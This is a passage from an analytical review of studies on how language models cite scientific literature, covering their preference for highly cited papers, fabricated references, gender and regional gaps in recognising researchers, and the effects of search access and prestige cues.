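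Human reference lists for the same text are the best baseline for that question, because the topic and the purpose of each citation are roughly the same. But if human authors already cite famous work too much, a model that matched them exactly would pass the test while doing the same. The human figure is also an average. If individual human reviews ranged from 12 to 38 percent, the invented review would be at the high end of normal, and the auditor would need to examine many more of the system's reviews to show that the system differs from people.

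### Tests against human reference lists

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), first posted in May 2024, reports the first controlled test of this kind. The researchers took 166 machine learning papers from four major conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), all of which appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave GPT-4 each paper's authors, venue, abstract and introduction, with the introduction's citations anonymized, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. The human authors' 3,066 references were the baseline. GPT-4 had no search tool, so it suggested every reference from memory.

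Over five runs, about 64 percent of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real paper. The median citation count of these papers was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. This difference is harder to interpret than a ratio because its relative size depends on the human median. If the human median were 100, the model's typical reference would be cited about 14 times as often, but if it were 1,326, only twice as often. GPT-4's references were still more highly cited when the researchers compared papers from the same period, or with similar title lengths, numbers of authors and venues. The gap was widest for papers from before 1989 and from 2010 onwards.

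Only about 7 percent of GPT-4's suggestions matched the reference the original paper cited in that spot, so GPT-4 wasn't simply reproducing memorized reference lists. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results and named more real papers, but their training data included the 166 papers and so could have contained some of the answers.

All 166 papers came from machine learning, a young field in which a few papers are extremely famous. A second study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), therefore sampled 10,000 journal papers from 19 fields, published between 1999 and 2021. The researchers gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper itself cited, 274,951 in total. About 43 percent of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a record in their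 database.

For each paper, the researchers calculated the median citation count of the human references and of the model's confirmed references, so that long reference lists wouldn't dominate the result. They then tested whether the differences tended to go in one direction. The model's references were more cited in every field. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted the counts for field and year, and when they counted only citations from a paper's first five or ten years. The median publication year was the same for the model's confirmed references and the human ones, so age doesn't explain the gap. The model suggested more books, which tend to collect many citations, but even its journal articles were cited about as often as the books people had chosen.

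In this study, too, the size of the measured preference depends heavily on the baseline. About 90 percent of GPT-4o's confirmed references were in the top 10 percent of their field and year by citations, and over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent. A random draw from the field would pick a top-1-percent paper 1 percent of the time, so GPT-4o looks more than 60 times as likely to choose one. But the researchers report that its rate was "more than twice" the human one. If that means two to three times, human authors chose a top-1-percent paper for 20 to 30 percent of their references. That is already 20 to 30 times the random rate, so most of GPT-4o's apparent preference is also present in human citations.

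Self-citation may explain part of the remaining gap. GPT-4o cited the papers' own authors much less often than they cited themselves, and most researchers' earlier papers are not famous. But in the conference papers that Liu and colleagues studied, at most 10 percent of citations were to the researchers themselves or their direct coauthors, which is too few to explain a doubling of the top-1-percent rate.

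### Popular choices within the right literature

A model could produce these results by listing the best-known papers in a field with little regard for the text. Mobini, Holst and colleagues tested this in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (ICLR 2026), using the same 10,000 papers and GPT-4o references. For each paper, they built a network of the paper and its references, linking any two if one cited the other. References on the same specific problem usually cite one another, so a well-chosen list produces a dense network.

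The researchers built a second network from the human references and a third from a random baseline, made by shuffling the human references among papers in the same field. Shuffling kept the field's overall mix of citation counts and publication years but removed the connection to each paper's subject. The researchers dropped references at random from the larger networks until all three were the same size, and measured features such as how many links each point had and how often two linked points shared a neighbour.

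They then trained a classifier to tell two kinds of network apart using only these features. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier distinguished human networks from shuffled ones with 90 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o's networks from shuffled ones with 93 percent, but its accuracy was only 61 percent when comparing GPT-4o's networks with human ones. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar. The models' confirmed references were therefore mostly connected to the right literature, and the popularity bias is a preference for the highly cited papers within it.

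This makes the bias harder to notice, because a specialist who glances at the list will see papers that belong there. It also makes network structure a poor test for popularity bias, because structure describes the links within a list and not how often other papers cite the ones on it. GPT-4o's references had far higher citation counts than the human ones, yet the networks looked nearly the same. When the researchers gave the classifier numerical representations of the titles, its accuracy in separating GPT-4o's lists from human ones rose to 83 percent, and a more complex classifier that combined text and structure reached 93 percent.

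The same research group in Brussels ran all three of these studies, and two of them share a dataset. Liu and colleagues work elsewhere and used different papers and six models, so their similar result is useful confirmation.

### When famous papers are easier to recall

All of these tests leave out references that the researchers couldn't confirm, which can overstate how often a model chooses popular papers. Suppose a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 45 of the famous ones and 15 of the obscure ones right. Famous papers make up 75 percent of the 60 confirmed references, even though the model had no preference for them.

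Algaba and colleagues found direct evidence of this selection effect in the GPT-4 experiment. The human references in spots where the model had invented a paper had fewer citations than those in spots where it had named a real one, so GPT-4 evidently did worse where the appropriate literature was obscure.

One way to correct for this is to compare the two lists only in the spots where the model named a real paper. This reduces the gap in medians by about 5 percent, from 1,326 to 1,257. The correction is incomplete because the model's remaining references have still passed a filter that favours famous papers, while the human references in the same spots have not.

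In the larger study, Algaba and colleagues used a stricter test. If GPT-4o produced 12 confirmed references for a paper, for example, they compared these with the 12 most cited references on the human list. This assumes the worst case, in which the model's choice of papers matches people's but it reproduces only the most famous ones correctly. If this fully explained the gap, the gap should disappear. It remained statistically significant in 14 of the 19 fields, but disappeared or became too uncertain in history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine.

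The sample had only 15 philosophy papers, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in that field. Medicine's result is harder to dismiss because it was one of the largest fields in the sample. But the test discards the human authors' least cited references, which gives them a large advantage, so the model could fail it and still be biased in medicine.

The top-1-percent figures depend more on the suggestions that had no match, which were more than half of GPT-4o's total. If all of those were failed attempts to cite less famous papers, only about 26 percent of its attempted citations would be to the top 1 percent, which is roughly the human rate. The true figure is higher, because some unmatched suggestions were certainly attempts to cite famous papers. But the claim that GPT-4o prefers such papers twice as much as people do depends on which papers the unmatched suggestions were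 meant to cite, which is unknown.

Comparisons between models suggest that selection isn't the main cause. If it were, the models with the fewest confirmed references should appear to favour famous papers most. Among the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest share of references they could match (82 percent) and the largest popularity gap for supporting citations. In Naser's audit, the two GPT-5 models fabricated least and had the highest median citation counts. The median rose from 743 to 1,036 between generations of OpenAI's small model as fabrication fell, and dropped from 743 to 362 between generations of Anthropic's small model as fabrication increased.

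These comparisons involve few models, which differ in many other ways. But they are consistent with a tradeoff in which a model avoids inventing references partly by keeping to papers it can recall reliably. A developer who rewarded a model only for citing real papers could therefore skew its lists further toward highly cited ones.

The selection effect inflates estimates of a model's preference for highly cited papers. It does not distort a count of which papers benefit, because a fabricated reference gives no real paper a citation and only confirmed references should be counted. In the invented review, the effect is tiny. Even if all 3 fabricated references had been attempts at papers outside the top 40, the top-decile share would be 35 percent instead of 36.

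### Whether published papers show the same bias

If models prefer famous papers and researchers use models, published reference lists might shift towards famous papers. Three large studies are relevant, but only one measures this shift.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) seems at first to confirm the laboratory results. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that applied AI methods, among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its furthest point. AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range than other papers. Papers that cited the same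 AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another.

Citations were also distributed more unequally among AI papers. Hao and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers, where 0 means all papers receive equally many citations and 1 means a single paper receives them all.

But these results concern AI used to analyse data, not to choose references. The most common methods in the sample included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. The Gini coefficient describes the citations that AI papers received, not the ones they made. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing occurs because AI methods draw scientists to topics with plenty of data. An early analysis of the period since 2022 gave consistent results, but the study doesn't test whether language models cite famous work.

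*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little narrowing of topics that coincided with the spread of language models. The researchers measured topic diversity by how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers differed. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases from licences, data statements and similar text. They didn't measure how popular the cited papers were, and averages over all papers could hide a change among the scientists who rely on models most.

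*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) did measure popularity, and its result points the other way. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, posted from January 2018 to June 2024, and used a detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such paper onwards. Using 101.6 million citations, they compared adopters' references before and after that point with those of similar non-adopters.

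After adopting language models, authors were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and their references were on average 0.379 years younger and had 2.34 percent fewer citations, measured on a logarithmic scale. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models lead researchers to a more diverse literature. The result for books wasn't significant on SSRN, and the sizes of the effects varied between archives.

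The study also compared readers who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023, the Bing readers began to open books 26.3 percent more often relative to the Google readers, and to open papers that were slightly newer and less cited.

The fall of 2.34 percent is small, and age may explain it. References that are four and a half months younger have had less time to collect citations, so a list's citation count could fall by 2 percent without any change in the preference for highly cited work. It is safer to conclude that popularity did not increase than that it decreased. The researchers also caution that they can't show that language models caused any of these changes, since early users may have been changing their habits anyway.

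AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real. This selection should have made LLM adopters' references look more popular, so it can't explain why those references didn't look more popular.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory results, because the two kinds of study measure different things. In the laboratory, a model without search generated every reference. Kusumegi and colleagues identified people who used a model to write an abstract, many of whom may have chosen all their references themselves. The Bing readers used AI to find papers, but it had a live search engine, which can find work that a model would never suggest without search. Researchers who ask a model for suggestions may also discard the famous papers because they have already cited them, and keep only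 the unfamiliar ones.

But the *Science* study limits how much models can have influenced published reference lists by then. Suppose models had chosen a tenth of the adopters' references, and these were cited three times as much as the ones the adopters would have picked themselves. The typical citation count of the whole list would have risen by about 12 percent, which should have been easy to see in a dataset of this size. Either models chose far fewer references, or something else, such as better search, offset their preference for famous papers. The data end in June 2024, before research agents became available, so they are weak evidence about texts like the invented review, in which a system chose every reference.

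## Measuring which researchers receive the credit

Citation counts for papers don't show which researchers receive the credit, which matters when universities decide whom to hire and promote. The invented review cites 35 of the 40 most popular papers on its topic. Its top-decile share would be 36 percent whether those papers came from 35 different teams or one famous lab wrote half of them. To find out who benefits, the auditor has to identify the researchers who wrote each cited paper and look up how prominent they already are.

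### From a name to a person

For a real paper, the auditor can start with the author profiles in a database such as OpenAlex, but these profiles contain two kinds of error. The database sometimes splits one person's work between two profiles, so each understates that researcher's output, or merges two people with the same name into a single profile that overstates the output of both. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, note that merging is a particular risk for Asian names written in the Latin alphabet.

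A fabricated reference is harder to match to a researcher because it provides names but no paper. Suppose the invented review credits a nonexistent paper to "Wei Zhang", and the database has 300 researchers with that name. The auditor can compare the review's topic with each candidate's publications and accept a match only if one of them has worked on a similar topic. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* makes this comparison with embeddings, which are numerical representations of each paper's content.

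The rule for choosing between namesakes can create the bias that the auditor is looking for. When several people in OpenAlex had the same name, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' software picked the most cited one. If three namesakes have 5,000, 200 and 10 citations, the software always reports 5,000. The researchers checked 38 names by hand and found that the software was right about 95 percent of the time, but they checked whether the person existed, not whether the software had picked the right namesake.

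Matching by topic may also favour productive researchers, since someone with 300 papers is more likely to have written something relevant than someone with three. The auditor should match the names in real references in the same way, so that any bias affects both groups. The real references should also come from the same field and month, because publication counts differ between fields and grow over time.

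### Inferring gender and origin

Bibliographic databases rarely record gender or ethnicity, so most audits infer them from names. The data that Sánchez-Guzmán's team used assign a gender only when the software's confidence is at least 80 percent. This leaves 19 percent of the 6.7 million researchers, and 28 percent of the physicists, without a label. Researchers labeled as women make up 26 percent of all 6.7 million, but 33 percent of those with a label, so auditors have to treat missing labels the same way in both groups they compare.

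Wrong labels usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose women are 30 percent of the authors in one list and 20 percent in another, and the software mislabels a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men. It will report 34 and 26 percent, so the gap will shrink from 10 points to 8. But if the software makes more errors with names from one country, and those names are more common in one list, it can report a gap that doesn't exist.

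Ethnicity labels are much less reliable. When two people labelled 100 names for Sánchez-Guzmán's team, they agreed on only 64, with a kappa of 0.49. Fourteen of the 36 disagreements were over whether a name was White or Black. The software was trained mainly on American records, such as Florida's voter register, and works poorly on names from elsewhere. At best, these labels show how a stranger might classify a name, so small differences between ethnic groups in such audits mean little.

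### Who gets named in fabricated references

Zhao's team looked up the authors named in arXiv papers' references. The team had not identified individual fabrications, so it could not directly compare the authors named in fabricated references with those named in real ones. It gave each unmatched reference a probability *p* of being fabricated and *q* = 1 − *p* of having gone unmatched for an ordinary reason, such as a garbled title.

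As an invented example, suppose 0.5 percent of references had no match before language models and 0.9 percent have none now. The increase of 0.4 points is the estimated share of fabrications, so an unmatched reference now has a 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent, chance of being fabricated. The team put its probabilities into a regression:

*y* = α + γ + δ + β*p* + θ*q* + ε

where *y* is a characteristic of the cited author, such as the number of earlier publications, α is a constant, γ and δ adjust for field and time, and ε is the remaining variation. References with a match have *p* = *q* = 0. So β is the difference between authors in fabricated references and authors in matched ones, and θ is the same difference for ordinary failures.

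To continue the example, suppose authors in matched references average 50 publications. Authors in unmatched references averaged 40 before language models, when every failure to match was ordinary, and average 60 now. If the five ninths of today's unmatched references that are ordinary failures still average 40, the fabricated four ninths must average 85 for the overall average to be 60. Authors in fabricated references would then have 70 percent more publications than authors in matched ones, but comparing all unmatched references with matched ones would show a difference of only 20 percent.

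The method assumes that the people named in ordinary failures are still of the same kinds as before. If the average for ordinary failures had risen from 40 to 45, the answer in the example would be about 79 instead of 85, which would not reverse the result.

Authors named in fabricated references were 22.2 percent less likely to match a real profile than authors named in real references, so models often invent the authors as well as the paper. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of how models reconstruct researchers' coauthor lists, quotes a reply in which a model gave five names as "an example answer based on a hypothetical search".

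The names that did match belonged to prominent researchers, who had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. Some of this difference could come from the selection effect that also inflates the popularity of papers, because a model that misspells an obscure researcher's name produces no match. The figures still fairly describe which real people models name.

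Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common in fabricated references than in real ones, a relative increase of 7.6 percent. This implies that about 84 percent of the names in real references were male, compared with about 91 percent in fabricated ones. If all the other names were female, the same difference lowered the share of women from about 16 to 9 percent, a relative drop of two fifths, which looks much larger than the 7.6 percent increase for men. The team calls its evidence on gender suggestive.

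Fabricated references named smaller teams than real ones and followed the usual author order less closely. In many fields the last author is the senior one, but the share of references whose last author was more prominent than the first was 12 percentage points lower among fabricated references. This would be expected if models combine familiar names from a field regardless of who leads the lab.

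Real references that a model suggested matter more for credit than fabricated ones, and are probably far more common. Zhao's team therefore examined the valid references in papers that also contained fabricated ones. It compared them with the references in other papers, matched by month, subfield and length of reference list. The valid references also tended to go to more productive and more cited researchers.

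This evidence is only suggestive because nobody knows which of the valid references came from a model. These papers also came from much less experienced researchers than comparable papers did, and newcomers may cite famous people more often with or without AI. Matching on subfield and list length doesn't remove that difference in experience.

Following the same authors over time would be a better test. Kusumegi and colleagues did this and found no increase in the popularity of cited papers. Their team shares four members with Zhao's. But Zhao's team studied papers in which somebody had apparently accepted references without looking them up, so models probably chose a larger share of the references in those papers than in the ones Kusumegi's team studied.

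### Changing only the authors' names

Published references can't show whether a model responds to an author's gender, because men's and women's papers also differ in age, topic and fame. Jiangen He's experiment with men's and women's names, mentioned earlier and posted in August 2025, removes those differences. *Who Gets Cited?* (2026) took 660 articles from 22 fields and replaced the author names on the works they cited with invented names that were all clearly male or all clearly female. A model received an article's title and abstract with a list of 20, 30 or 48 of these works, and usually had to choose the 10 most relevant. Every work appeared under both men's and women's names across the lists.

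He measured the result with a normalized selection difference:

NSD = (*m* − *f*)/(*m* + *f*)

where *m* is how often the model selected a work when it appeared under men's names, and *f* is how often it did so under women's names. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 0.05 means that the model chose works under men's names about 11 percent more often.

GPT-4o scored 0.031 when most names in the list were male and 0.020 when most were female, so it chose works under men's names about 6 and 4 percent more often, respectively. Claude Sonnet scored 0.020 and −0.021, so it favoured the majority gender by about 4 percent in both cases. Claude Haiku also followed the majority, while GPT-4o-mini showed no consistent bias. The differences tended to be larger in longer lists and smallest in the social sciences.

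When half the names were male and half female, no model showed a significant preference. This is odd for GPT-4o, because a simple preference for men's names should appear in balanced lists too. Perhaps the balance of a list changes how the model chooses, or the balanced test was too small to detect a difference of about 5 percent.

These effects are real but small. Suppose 30 percent of the works in a candidate pool have female authors. At GPT-4o's rate in lists with mostly male names, women would receive 28.7 percent of the references, or about one fewer in a list of 100 than their share of the pool. A preference of this size can't explain the much larger gender gap that Zhao's team estimated for fabricated references. That gap more likely comes from which names a model can recall.

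### Which researchers models recognize

Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested recall directly. They gave three models the names of 100,000 physicists and asked for each person's research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions. A physicist counted as recognized only if the answer agreed with the records. For comparison, the researchers checked who had a Wikipedia profile. They then adjusted the rates for citations, publications and career stage:

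| | Men, unadjusted | Women, unadjusted | Men, adjusted | Women, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.79% | 0.80% | 2.34% | 1.52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.45% | 1.16% | 0.59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.45% |
| Wikipedia | 1.26% | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.12% |

Claude recognized men 3.5 times as often as women before the adjustment and 1.5 times as often afterwards. The adjustment removed the gender gap in Wikipedia's coverage but left one in every model, so the models don't simply reproduce that coverage. Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71 percent of the men and 57 percent of the women.

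The regional gaps were larger. After the same adjustment, Claude recognized 3.3 percent of physicists in North America and 0.8 percent of those in Asia. The corresponding rates for Wikipedia were 1.6 and 0.6 percent. But the prompt gave only a name, so a model could accurately describe a different researcher with the same name and be counted as failing to recognize the intended one. That would lower the rates most where many researchers share a few surnames, and could account for part of the low rate in Asia.

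In a smaller test, the same study reversed the question by giving a model a physicist's field and affiliations and asking for the name. The model named 26 percent of the women and 27 percent of the men. When the researchers added collaborators, and then publications instead, the rates were slightly higher for women than for men, though well within the margin of error. This task is closer to citation, because a writer usually starts with the work and needs to know who did it. The gender gap in recognition may therefore overstate the gap in credit when a model is given details of the work.

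The researchers also looked at 53 physicists whose Wikipedia pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. They estimated that having a page raised the chance of recognition by 27 percentage points compared with similar physicists. However, people often get a page because they have won a prize or been in the news, and that coverage could also have entered the training data.

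### Asking models to name experts

Three papers titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, all co-authored by Lisette Espín-Noboa, audit how models recommend researchers. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend physicists. The models mostly named real people, but favoured senior, productive and highly cited researchers. They also named too many White researchers and too few Asian ones.

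In the second study, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models about physicists twice a day for a month. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, changed which names appeared but barely changed the kinds of people named. A user who keeps asking for more names may therefore get new people with the same profile.

The third paper, by Sánchez-Guzmán's team, covers 43 models, six fields and 928,800 requests. Each prompt told the model it was a student or a recruiter in one of five countries. The country affected the diversity of the names far more than the choice of model did. Prompts set in Japan produced the researchers with the highest citation counts and the lists with the least variety by ethnicity and country, though merged profiles might have inflated those counts. The models were 33 percentage points better at matching the requested career stage when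 the user wanted a senior professor than a junior one.

The length of the list can make such audits misleading. If 30 percent of a field's researchers are women, a list of one name must be all male or all female, so it can't reflect that share, while a list of ten can match it exactly. Sánchez-Guzmán's team points out that longer lists scored better on representation partly for this reason.

The other is the baseline, which for popularity was everyone in the database. The team reported the share of recommended researchers who were in the top third by citations, so random picks would score about 33 percent. But the prompts asked for professors with clear evidence of "independent and impactful research", and most of the 6.7 million people in the database are probably not professors. A careful human adviser would also score well above 33 percent, so the audit can't show whether models favour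 prominent researchers more than an adviser would.

### Why some studies find no bias

By contrast, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, and found no evidence that the models disproportionately named men, White researchers or people from developed countries. He cites this study in reporting that models may have "slightly corrected" such gaps. That goes further than Tian and colleagues' conclusion, because a lack of evidence for bias does not show that the models corrected it.

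Different baselines could explain most of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues compared the models' lists with 50 scholars in each area, selected by citation count and then screened by hand. Suppose 75 percent of a field's researchers are men, but men make up 90 percent of its most cited scholars. A model whose list is 90 percent male would match the gender balance of Tian's baseline but overrepresent men relative to the whole field, which the physics audits used as their baseline.

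The study could also have missed a real difference, because with 50 names in each list, a count of 45 men in one and 40 in the other could easily be chance. Many of the models' suggestions were also unusable. When the researchers checked recommended papers, Claude did best with a precision of 20 percent, and they counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as false. Even the result on fame is unclear, because according to the abstract the models recommended more highly cited papers, but the results section gives a lower average than in the baseline.

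Other studies show that models cite a paper's own authors much less often than people do. This could narrow the gender gap a little, because men cite their own work more than women do, according to research that He cites. The finding is consistent with the evidence on fame. If a model replaces eight of an author's self-citations with eight papers from a famous lab, the credit becomes more concentrated. The new references are also more socially distant from the author, so social distance alone is a poor sign of fairness.

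The gaps also depend on the task. They are large when a model has to recall people, as in the recognition test, and probably when it invents a reference, but small when it chooses from a list or starts with details of the work. These studies used different models and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model given a good list of candidates would spread credit more evenly than one citing from memory.

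Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that two Gemini models named a group of researchers less diverse in gender and ethnicity when web search was turned on. They think this may be because web search favours people who are already visible online, who tend to be senior or based in richer countries.

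## Finding the cause of skewed citation and testing remedies

In the invented review, 36 percent of the references went to the 40 most popular papers in the pool, compared with 22 percent for human reviewers. The finished list can't show what caused the 14-point difference. The model may have remembered famous papers more accurately, or the search engine may have listed them first. The model may also have responded to well-known venues, high citation counts, or something in the abstracts. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding citation counts, for example, won't help if the obscure papers never reached the model.

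Researchers separate these causes by holding part of the process fixed. If they turn off search, every reference must come from the model's memory. If they give the model a fixed set of papers, search no longer affects which ones it can choose. If they also hide author names, venues and citation counts, any remaining preference must come from the text itself or from the model recognizing the paper by it. The studies that do this use different papers and models, so their effects can't simply be added up.

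### What models remember

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without search, and checked all 100 references by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated. Niimi then scored how closely each reference to a real paper matched the true record, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The scores rose with the paper's citation count *c*:

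similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 ln(*c*)

Every tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the predicted score, which is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation counts explained 56 percent of the variation in scores.

Niimi also reports that accurate recall starts to replace guesswork at around 90 citations, and that above about 1,200 the model reproduces references almost word for word. The upper threshold is shaky because it is the citation count of the least cited paper (1,248) among the near-perfect references, and the model got some far more cited papers wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and venue for a paper on retrieval-augmented generation with 12,218 citations.

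Fabricated references apparently account for most of another difference that Niimi reports. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 on a scale from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (correct), and the rest averaged 0.725. An invented paper has no citations, so the 17 fabrications were apparently all in the lower group. Without them, that group would average about 1.09, and the difference would shrink by more than two thirds.

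GPT-4.1's recall of titles and first authors improved steadily as a paper's citations rose, but it got co-authors and journals mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. These errors can move credit toward better-known people. For a paper on "Switch Transformers" by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, the model listed Shazeer, a co-author of the original Transformer paper, as first author and replaced Fedus and Zoph with four people who hadn't written the Switch paper.

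The study covers one model and one field. Because GPT-4.1 chose which papers to name, the study can't separate how well the model recalls a paper from how readily it suggests one. A cleaner test would select papers in advance, from obscure to famous, and ask the model to complete each reference.

A model's memory of the literature also depends on what its developers could collect for training. In Naser's audit of ten models without search, 77 to 92 percent of the confirmed references were open access, compared with 50 to 55 percent of the literature as a whole. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since one of the four fields tested was AI, where most papers are free online. But the fabrication rates fit the same explanation, at 26.6 percent in AI and language research and 50.1 percent in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals.

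### What search puts in front of the model

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested the effect of access directly. They started from a published human review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, which had identified 102 articles that use the term. Five AI tools searched for these articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. The researchers then ran two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without a university library login:

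| Share of articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 41% | 80% | 15% | 77% |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |
| On Wiley's platform | 34% | 85% | 19% | 85% |

Most of the articles the agents missed at first were inaccessible to them, for reasons that had little to do with the articles' merit. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles without a login. Codex got through and found 8. Wiley offers older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search can't find phrases in them. The number of results also depended on the database. Web of Science, which covers titles,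 abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the term, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

The login test used one weather term and one run per condition, and it measured which articles the agents reached, not how often those articles were cited. Without a login, both agents found recent articles more easily than old ones. Recent articles have had less time to collect citations, so poor access could even make a list look less skewed toward popular work.

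Restricting a tool to open-access papers has similarly mixed effects. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites estimates that more than 80 percent of papers are open access in astronomy but fewer than 10 percent in pharmacy. Researchers in high-income countries write roughly 80 percent of the articles whose authors pay an open-access fee, so the restriction favours them. But most of the highest-impact journals require subscriptions, so the restriction also excludes some of the most famous work.

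Searching open-access text may also shift credit to the wrong papers. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) describes how the contents of subscription articles reach the open literature when open-access papers cite and restate them. The research assistant Asta, from the nonprofit Ai2, searches passages from more than 12 million open-access papers, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). If such a tool finds an idea only in a restatement and cites that paper, the later authors get the credit.

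The order of search results can affect which evidence a model reads, even when every paper is available. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave two models a fixed pool of medical studies for each of 200 questions and changed only the order, putting studies that supported a conclusion first in one run and opposing studies first in another. The average direction of the evidence the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor could test for popularity bias the same way, by sorting a pool by citation count in one run and shuffling it in another.

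An agent also decides which results to open and when to stop. Xiao and colleagues separate the effects of these decisions by running each search in four versions, in which either the agent or a random draw selects the documents and either the agent or a fixed limit ends the search. Suppose, as a hypothetical citation example, that the most popular tenth of papers make up 10 percent of what the agent reads under random selection and a fixed limit. The share is 22 percent if the agent only selects, 11 percent if it only decides when to stop, and 28 percent if it does both. Selection alone adds 12 percentage points and stopping alone adds 1. The remaining 5 points of the 18-point increase appear only when the agent makes both decisions.

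Xiao and colleagues also developed a statistical correction that uses the documents an agent happened to read to estimate what the whole pool supports. It reduced the effect of ordering by 39 percent in the medical test. They prove that a perfect correction of this kind can't measure how much the ordering mattered, because it gives the same answer for every ordering. To measure the effect of ranking, an auditor has to change the ranking and compare the uncorrected results.

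Relevant papers get lost both during the search and when agents choose among the results. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. The search tool's top 100 results contained 70 percent of these papers, and the agents found almost none of the others. Of the inspiring papers that did appear in the results, one agent kept 57 percent in its top choices and another kept 48 percent. For every 100 inspiring papers, the search therefore missed 30 and the agents dropped another 30 to 36. *Inspire* (2026), a similar test based on 476 computer science papers, found that the largest loss came from papers that never appeared in the search results.

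In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found only 21 percent of the papers that experts had cited. Some of the missing papers may not matter much, since *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the gap between AI and human lists to people citing within their own co-author networks. Losing papers at random wouldn't skew a list, so to connect these losses to popularity, researchers would have to compare the citation counts of the papers kept and dropped at each stage.

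### Changing only the signs of prestige

Prestige can affect which paper a model picks from its candidates. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* tested this by swapping the authors, venues and citation counts of prestigious and obscure papers while keeping titles and abstracts fixed. Eight models chose the best of ten papers for each of 250 questions, before and after the swap. The choice changed in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons, or 39 percent.

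Some of these changes could be random, because the models ran at their default settings and might answer the same question differently a second time. But the models switched toward papers with more prestigious details more often than chance would explain. Giving mid-ranking papers elite details, without taking any away from the others, changed 22 percent of the choices.

In a pilot with three small models, a paper's venue had the most influence, followed by its authors' h-indices, which combine output and citations. The paper's citation count mattered less than half as much as its venue, and the authors' institutions hardly mattered. An experiment that hid only the citation count would therefore leave most of the prestige cues visible.

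### Selection with prestige hidden

Alemohammad and colleagues tested citation choices without search or visible signs of prestige. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They kept each paper's real title and abstract, gave it an invented author surname and a random year, and hid its venue and citation count. Each of 120 prompts contained 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and a request for a short review or position piece citing at most 10 of them.

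The test covered eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The twelve papers each model cited most, the top tenth, received between 23.3 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its citations, compared with 15.6 percent for random choices.

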